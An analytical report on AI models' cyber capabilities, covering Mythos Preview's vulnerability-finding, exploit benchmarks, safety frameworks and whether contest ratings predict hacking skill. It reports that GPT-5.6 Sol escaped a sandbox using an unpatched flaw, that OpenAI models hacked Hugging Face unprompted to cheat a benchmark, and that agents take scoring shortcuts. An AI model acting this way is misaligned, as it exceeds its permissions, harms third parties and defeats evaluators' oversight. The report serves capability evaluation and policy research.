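### Did Mythos find more flaws, or just search harder?

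Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI examined the two claims separately and found much better evidence for the leap in exploitation. It combined the benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

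Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because the older benchmarks were nearly saturated. The later version did much better on several of the newer tests, but the confidence intervals still overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Epoch AI found no public benchmark for vulnerability discovery that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had recorded in CVE, a public system that gives each known flaw a standard number. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

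But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so we can't tell from the count alone how much came from a better model and how much from more searching. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to the effort spent searching, an older model would have found as many with 3.6 times the effort.

The partners' own accounts leave the same doubt, because none that Epoch AI quotes gives the results of an older model searching the same code with the same budget. Amazon's cloud division did say Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. Mozilla said it was as good as elite researchers but found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said advanced models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

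The strongest counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to check its code. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI also says the maintainers were pleased with the low number of false alarms, which seems inconsistent with four of the five reported vulnerabilities not being real, unless the maintainers were also counting reports of ordinary bugs. A heavily checked project may have few serious flaws left to find, so this result can't show how the models compare on neglected code.

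AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is the best evidence that discovering flaws doesn't require the strongest model. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large project, because someone has already chosen which code to examine.

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw. A small model reads them one by one and flags four of the five, but it also flags 3% of the sound ones. That produces about 300 false alarms, so a person has to check about 76 reports for each real flaw found. If a stronger model flags the same four flaws but only 0.1% of the sound functions, the person has to check about 3.5 reports for each real flaw. The two models would get the same score on a test that includes only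 the flawed functions.

Epoch AI similarly thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Exploit development helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Finding flaws and exploiting them are therefore less separate in practice than in the benchmarks.

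### Evidence since June

FrontierCyber provides some of the missing comparison by testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same systems at the same time. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. If both models cost the same per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, so more spending doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The result doesn't separate discovery from exploitation, because a model must find a flaw and exploit it to solve a challenge.

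The previous step, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, looks quite different. GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), but GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious ones. The cost per success was about the same or slightly higher. One flaw, in a widely used database, let someone with a read-only account take control of the database and run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that an experienced person would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another flaw, in current phones from a major manufacturer, let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files.

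A third case shows that an attacker doesn't always need to discover a flaw, but can learn of it from a published fix that users haven't installed yet. GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. It looked through recent changes to the sandbox's public source code and found a fix that a developer had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw. The model had a working exploit about five hours after the fix appeared, and the next official release, which included the fix, came out four days later.

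Irregular has reported the flaws to the companies concerned, but it gives few details because some may still be present in systems that people use. A count of flaws found by AI may cover reported, confirmed or repaired flaws. For curl, there were five reports and one confirmed flaw. The CVE counts are closer to counts of confirmed flaws, but they lag behind the discoveries and include flaws that people found without AI.

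In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, without being instructed to. They were taking a security benchmark and attacked the company to try to cheat. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), written after the attack, argues that earlier results from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, FrontierCyber and the cyber ranges had already shown that models could do this.

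Most break-ins have needed much less skill. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

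That changed in the autumn. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency says that the attackers used no new weaknesses, and that many attacks rely on cheap open models and existing hacking software. AI is making these attacks faster and cheaper, even when attackers don't use the best model at exploit development.

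### Which tests count in safety decisions

When OpenAI releases a model, it reports results on its own set of CTFs, 15 private cyber ranges and CVE-Bench. It counts a range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass 81% of the time, so a pass shows only that the model can sometimes carry out the attack.

OpenAI uses these results in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model can reach the "High" level for cybersecurity before it can carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.3-Codex did very well on short tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes "High" as a cautious category that early warning signs can trigger.

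CyScenarioBench is one of the few tests that several developers use. GPT-6 Astra averages 59% on it, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has reported 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Google reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta reported 0% for Muse Spark. Irregular told Epoch AI that the figures from different developers are comparable. Anthropic also has private tests, including one that requires a model to find flaws in open-source programs as well as exploit them.

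Google DeepMind has a method for deciding which skills to test. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), ten security experts at Google estimated how many days of work each phase of some major past attacks would take a typical Google expert without AI. A phase counts as a bottleneck if it requires at least 10% of the total resources. If AI took over a phase that is 5% of the work, a skilled attacker would save at most 5%, so Google concentrates on the longer phases. This reasoning works less well for a novice, who may not be able to finish even a short phase without help.

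AISI uses its own short tasks and ranges to advise the British government, and it sometimes works with its American counterpart, CAISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the Chinese model with others on ExploitBench. Axios reports that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing advanced models.

None of these assessments uses contest ratings. Of the benchmarks Epoch AI collected, the closest to ordinary programming is NL2Bash, in which a model translates plain instructions into computer commands. A rating could also miss differences that are important for security. OpenAI offers approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in tasks such as finding zero-days and combining exploits, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. A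 Codeforces rating for the standard model would not measure what that training added.

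## Do models with higher ratings do better at security tasks?

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between models' contest ratings and their scores on security tests. Guo and colleagues took o3's gains over o1 in contests and software repair as evidence that attackers could get more out of AI, but neither gain was measured on a security test.

Very few models have both a competitive programming rating and a score on security tasks, so we also consider how closely models' scores on different tests correlate, and whether training a model on one kind of task makes it better at another.

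### Models with both scores

These are the closest matches between a contest rating and a security score for the same version of a model.

| Model | Contest rating | Security score | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 3,471 (Codeforces) | 88.1% on CyberGym | Both figures are second-hand |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,168 (Codeforces) | 52.4% on AISI's expert-level CTF challenges | DeepSeek published the rating and AISI ran the security test, perhaps with different settings |
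| o4-mini | 2,116 (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 2.5% on CyberGym | The rating is for the high reasoning setting, and the CyberGym score may not be |

(The news site gentic.news gives GPT-5.4's score on AISI's challenges.)

The security tests and the ratings probably also allowed different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI says both security tests count one attempt per task. DeepSeek allowed ten submissions per problem when it rated V4-Pro, and it may have used the same method for the two Codeforces ratings in the table.

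Three models and two different security tests are too few to establish a correlation. V4.1-Flash scores higher than o4-mini on both sides of the table, but it is also more than a year newer. Even eight models that had all taken the same two tests would barely be enough, because a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on each test, would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

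Epoch AI's general index combines results from many benchmarks, but it can't supply more pairs because it leaves out Elo-type ratings. Its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Developers could get round this by publishing the share of contest problems a model solved along with its rating.

### What a raw correlation could hide

If someone did collect enough pairs of ratings and security scores, the first thing to check would be whether release date explains any correlation. Newer models do better at almost everything. Reported Codeforces ratings rose from 1,673 for o1 to 3,471 for V4.1-Flash in about two years, while AISI's cyber time horizon doubled every few months. Any two scores that rise this fast will correlate strongly across models from different years, even if they have nothing else in common.

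A standard formula removes the effect of the date. If r is the correlation between the two scores, and a and b are each score's correlation with the release date, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If programming ratings and security scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with the date, a raw correlation of 0.81 between them falls to zero after controlling for date, and a raw correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.47.

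Adjusting for release date can also remove part of the real connection between the two scores, if general ability rises over time and improves both. The adjusted figure shows only whether the higher-rated of two models released at the same time is likely to be the better hacker.

Looking only at current models avoids the problem of dates, but their ratings are very close together. The five Codeforces ratings mentioned so far for models released in 2026 run from 3,052 to 3,471, with a standard deviation of about 185 points. Adding o1, o3 and the first rating of DeepSeek-R1 raises the standard deviation to about 665. If a correlation is r in the wider group, and the narrower group has k times its standard deviation, the correlation in the narrower group will be about

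rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

Here k is 185/665, or 0.28, so a correlation of 0.80 across all eight models would shrink to about 0.35 among the five recent ones. The formula assumes that security scores rise steadily with ratings and vary by the same amount at every rating. Errors in the ratings would lower the correlation further. A weak correlation among the best models would therefore be poor evidence that contest skill is unrelated to hacking. Even if the correlation across several years were strong, it would be equally poor evidence that a 50-point lead at the top means anything for security.

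Selection can even turn a positive correlation negative. A well-known claim about human programmers may be an example. According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), a team at Google in the mid-2000s built a model of which employee features predicted good performance, and taking part in programming competitions got a negative score. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, later told an audience that winning contests had counted against people on the job. According to *Berksons paradox* (2015), he suggested this might be because winners are used to finding a quick solution and moving on, which may not suit the job.

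The same post gives an example in which no such habit is needed. Suppose a university scores applicants on contests and job performance, each from 0 to 100, and the two scores are unrelated. It admits everyone with a total of at least 150. An applicant with 55 on contests needs at least 95 on job performance, while one with 100 on contests needs only 50. If all scores are equally common, the university admits one applicant in eight, and the correlation between the two scores among those admitted is −0.5. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) suggests that Google made a similar mistake by giving contest success too much weight in hiring, which let people who were good at contests get in with weaker skills elsewhere.

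Norvig has since said that the negative correlation appeared in a small early data set and went away when Google collected more data.

Both explanations apply to AI models. A pattern across three models, or even ten, can easily disappear with more data. Developers also choose which models to release and which scores to publicise. If they release small models only when those models are unusually good at either contests or security, the published scores could show a negative correlation even if the two abilities rise together across all the models they train.

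### One ability behind many tests

If a contest rating is only a sign of general ability, models' scores on very different tests should rise and fall together, and they largely do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) examined the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden dimensions that could explain why scores correlate. One dimension was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance.

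A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the general factor. LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems, has a loading of 0.926. Squaring that gives 0.86, so the general factor accounts for about 86% of the differences between models on LiveCodeBench. The 75% is the average of the ten benchmarks' squared loadings.

If two benchmarks share only the general factor, their correlation should be the product of their loadings on it. We can use this to estimate how well contest problems should predict Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Of the ten benchmarks, Terminal-Bench looks most like an attacker's daily work, though it isn't a security test.

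| Benchmark | Main subject | Implied correlation with Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 0.77 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.77 |
| AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | 0.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 0.64 |

(Haznitrama and colleagues report the loadings, from which these correlations follow.)

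On these figures, science quiz scores and programming contest results are about equally good at predicting how well a model uses a computer. If hacking ability follows the same pattern as Terminal-Bench scores, a high contest rating is a warning sign, but so is a high science score. The analysis cannot show that hacking follows this pattern, because none of the ten benchmarks tests security.

The analysis also includes models of very different strength, which makes a general factor look more dominant. *DevBench* (2026) compares nine models on six kinds of coding task in six programming languages. Its correlations between kinds of task range from 0.16 to 0.74 and average 0.44, while the loadings above imply an average of 0.75 for the ten benchmarks. The lowest correlation is between using a software library's functions correctly and understanding what a piece of code is for. Both skills are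 useful for finding flaws, but a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. The correlations may be lower simply because the nine models are closer in ability than the 156 are, which would be another effect of a narrow range.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a clearer exception in a test of visual patterns. Models' scores on it had almost no correlation with their average on general benchmarks (0.09), but correlated strongly with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles (0.87). The second correlation is a rough estimate because only six models had scores on both pattern tests. Still, the result shows how an ability can be mostly separate from the general factor and go unnoticed until someone includes a second test of the same kind.

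There is also some doubt about what the general factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that in such analyses it is often a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so scores on different tests can correlate even when the tests require separate skills. Similarly, among children aged five to 15, height and vocabulary correlate only because both increase with age.

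Kearns tested a statistical model that accounts for the size of AI models before looking for abilities. It fitted the scores of open models better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new tasks better than observational scaling laws, a method that predicts a model's results from a few numbers that summarize its benchmark scores. This correction would be hard to make for the models that matter most in security, because developers rarely publish their sizes.

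The reason ratings correlate with hacking ability hardly matters to someone who only wants a warning sign, since a large model is likely to be better at hacking either way. But if the reason is model size, a higher rating achieved without making the model larger, for example through contest training, would not imply any improvement at hacking.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the closest thing to a general factor that includes security. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number for a model's general ability, and the Cyber ECI is the version for security. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI, which could mean that hacking ability doesn't always rise with general ability.

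The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. It's the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. If D is 150 and α is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%.

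Epoch AI first estimates the difficulty and slope of 34 cyber benchmarks and the general benchmarks together. It then holds those values fixed and finds the C that best fits each model's scores on the cyber benchmarks alone. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, so the index can compare models that different laboratories tested.

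The scores come from tests with different budgets. OpenAI's CTF results allow 12 attempts, one of Anthropic's tests allows eight, and AISI's usually count one. This matters little if every model has the same budget on a given benchmark, because extra attempts then make that benchmark look easier for all of them. But the method can't correct for one model having more tokens than the others on the same test, and AISI found that performance in simulated attacks keeps rising with the budget.

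Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on the cyber index doesn't show whether the model had improved mainly at security or at everything. If it was also seven months ahead on the general index, the general factor could explain the whole lead. Epoch AI's June analysis tracks only the cyber index, and the early version of Mythos Preview has no general ECI.

A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does better on cyber benchmarks than on the rest. Epoch AI scales the two indices to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether security skills have improved faster than general ones over several years. They can show a sudden lead by one model or by one developer's models.

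Anthropic has its own, larger index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then compared the slopes. But most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the scale uncertain. The index's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's because the two sets of results share few benchmarks.

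Not everyone agrees that Mythos Preview was far ahead even in security. *How good is Mythos?* cites CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted. Epoch AI gives CyberGym less weight because it regards the benchmark as nearly saturated. But V4.1-Flash later scored 88.1%, so the benchmark had room to show a larger gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

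Both analyses may be right, because they use different tasks. CyberGym only requires a model to cause a crash, while much of the jump on Epoch AI's index came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench and longer attacks. Mythos Preview may have improved a lot at exploit development and only as much as expected at reproducing crashes. If so, even one security score can't substitute for another, and a contest rating, as a single number, could not have predicted both results.

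### Does training on one task help with another?

We can't tell from correlations whether making a model better at contests also makes it better at hacking. To find out, someone has to change a model's training and see what else changes.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) did this for ordinary programming in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They took seven public models that other groups had trained to fix reported software faults, as in SWE-bench, and compared each with the model it was built from. The training had raised SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 percentage points.

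They then gave all the models four other tests. Three used code from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so the models should have had a good chance of showing an improvement. The fourth was LiveCodeBench. Counting the results separately for each test gives a more varied picture than the overall total of ten improvements and 18 declines:

| Test | Improved | Got worse | Median change (percentage points) |
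|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a missing function | 6 | 1 | +2.5 |
| Finishing a half-written function | 1 | 6 | −5.0 |
| Repairing a broken function | 1 | 6 | −6.7 |
| Contest problems (LiveCodeBench) | 2 | 5 | −0.9 |

The training may have helped a little with writing functions, but most models got worse at repairing them, even though they had trained on repairs. The test format probably explains part of the decline. In SWE-bench, a model can explore a project and run its code, while in the Django test it got one file and an error report and had to answer in one go. Two of the seven models also sometimes failed to follow the instructions for answering. Most of the changes on LiveCodeBench are too small to distinguish from chance, since each model took the test only once.

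Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on one Django task at a time. Scores on the task used for training rose by 5 to 23 points in all six cases. Scores on the other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, rose five times and fell 13 times.

Results were also mixed for models that had no such extra training. Qwen3-32B solved 61.0% of the contest problems and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.2%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was much better at finishing half-written functions (60.2% against 43.5%). The two were about equally good at repairs.

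If practice at fixing Django doesn't reliably help a model with other work on Django, it would be rash to assume that practice at contests helps it break into software. However, the study looked at fairly small models with narrow extra training. It also tested whether software work improves contest results, which is the reverse of what we want to know. One of the seven models, DeepSWE-Preview, improved on all three Django tests. Its developers used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solutions that work, so the method of training may matter as much as the subject, though one model is too little evidence to be sure.

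Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives security results for Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model built specifically for code. CWM does well for its size on software engineering tests. Meta gave it and three other open models ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The Hack The Box column shows the average share of intermediate steps completed, because no model took over any of the ten machines.

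| Model | Cybench | Hack The Box steps | Meta's exploit challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 10 of 40 | 41.0% | 1 of 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 of 40 | 41.9% | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 of 40 | 53.7% | 2 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 of 40 | 54.2% | 1 of 12 |

CWM is skilled with code, but it did not beat the other models on any of these tests. Llama 4 Maverick, a general model, solved the fewest Cybench challenges but completed the most Hack The Box steps. Meta attributed many failures in the exploit challenges to difficulty with long sequences of steps and to guessing when the model should have used a debugger. Better skill with algorithms would not fix either problem.

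This comparison is weaker evidence than a before-and-after test. The other three models are much larger, so CWM's training on code may have made up for its smaller size. The counts are also low. With ten successes out of 40, the true success rate could be from about 14% to 40%.

Refusals can also make it hard to compare contest ratings with security scores. In Meta's report, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy for a challenge without carrying it out, which Meta thinks may be a mild form of refusal. Developers train models to avoid helping with attacks, and this can lower a skilled model's security score. Contest problems don't provoke refusals, so two equally capable models could have the same contest rating and very different security scores.

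The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI avoided that problem by fine-tuning a version of gpt-oss for cyber tasks before testing it on CTF challenges and cyber ranges. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and stayed below OpenAI's "High" level. OpenAI left its results on university-level CTF challenges out of the comparison because the model had been trained on such challenges. The comparison with o3 measures what the fine-tuned model could do, but not how much of that ability came from the security training.

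The main evidence about what gave the strongest models their security skills is indirect. AISI interprets its CTF results as a sign that hacking skills have emerged as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding, without developers explicitly training for them, according to gentic.news. Of these, programming contests mostly test reasoning and coding. But AISI inferred the by-product explanation from the scores of finished models, which are consistent with several explanations. Developers have also started to train some models deliberately for security, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, so AISI's explanation may fit some models better than others.

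### What would count as the same skill?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have studied construct validity since the 1950s, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends an approach from that period for AI models. Under this approach, researchers write down how they expect the ability to relate to other abilities before they design a test, then check whether the scores follow that pattern. Freiesleben calls this set of expected relations a nomological network.

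The example in the paper is reasoning, and it uses a theory of human abilities with three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as reasoning are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. In these terms, solving contest problems and developing exploits are both narrow tasks, and the question is whether they belong to the same broad ability or meet only at the top. Freiesleben warns that the human theory may not fit AI models, but it gives researchers definite predictions to start from:

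| What researchers could measure | If the two share a specific skill | If they share only general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of security scores with contest ratings, compared with a maths test of equal quality | Higher for contests | About the same |
| Correlation between contests and security after removing the general factor | Clearly positive | About zero |
| Gain in security after contest training, compared with equal training in maths | Larger | About the same, perhaps none |

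Testing the first two predictions requires many more models with both scores, and security scores that reflect hacking skill, which flag counts don't always do. Milner and colleagues found that agents reached the exploitation stage in 89% of the runs where they earned a flag properly, but in only 42% of those where they used a shortcut. A correlation between ratings and raw flag counts could therefore partly reflect how good models are at finding shortcuts. Trying more methods didn't indicate skill either. Agents used the widest range of techniques on Cybench, where they recovered only 36% of the flags.

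Testing the third prediction requires only a controlled experiment with one base model. Researchers would make several copies of the model and train one on contest problems alone. Ginsburg's olympiad models, which were trained on 22,000 contest problems, show that this training is feasible. A second copy would get the same amount of training on math problems whose answers a program can check. This copy is essential because either kind of training could teach a model to reason for longer and check its work, which would help with almost any task. A third copy, trained on security challenges, would show how much improvement is possible.

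The original model and all the copies would then take the same contest, security and general tests. The researchers would need to remove contest problems and security write-ups that overlap with the tests, use the same harness throughout, and repeat the tests at several budgets. The base model should have little or no training to refuse to carry out attacks, since any further training can weaken refusals, and a model that refuses less can appear more skilled. The researchers should also check that each copy can still follow instructions and use its tools, which some of the models in Shibaev and colleagues' study could not do.

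The security tests should cover vulnerability discovery, exploit development and long attacks separately, because contest training might improve one and not another. They also need enough tasks to detect a small gain. Suppose contest training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 35%, with 15% of the tasks changing from failure to success or the reverse. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the five-point gain would be about 1.7 points, so the gain would be clear. With the 40 challenges in Cybench, the standard error would be about six points, and researchers could easily miss the gain.

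If the contest copy and the mathematics copy each gained five points in security, the benefit would have come from something general. If the contest copy gained five and the mathematics copy gained one, contests and hacking would share a more specific skill, at least in that model. A rise of several hundred points in the contest rating with no change in the security scores would be the most worrying result for anyone who relies on ratings.

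Each kind of training would need several runs, since two runs with the same data can produce different models. The result might also depend on model size. Researchers could afford the experiment with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, as in Shibaev and colleagues' study, but a small model may learn contest tricks where a larger one learns skills that carry over to security tasks. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes would show whether this transfer increases with model size.
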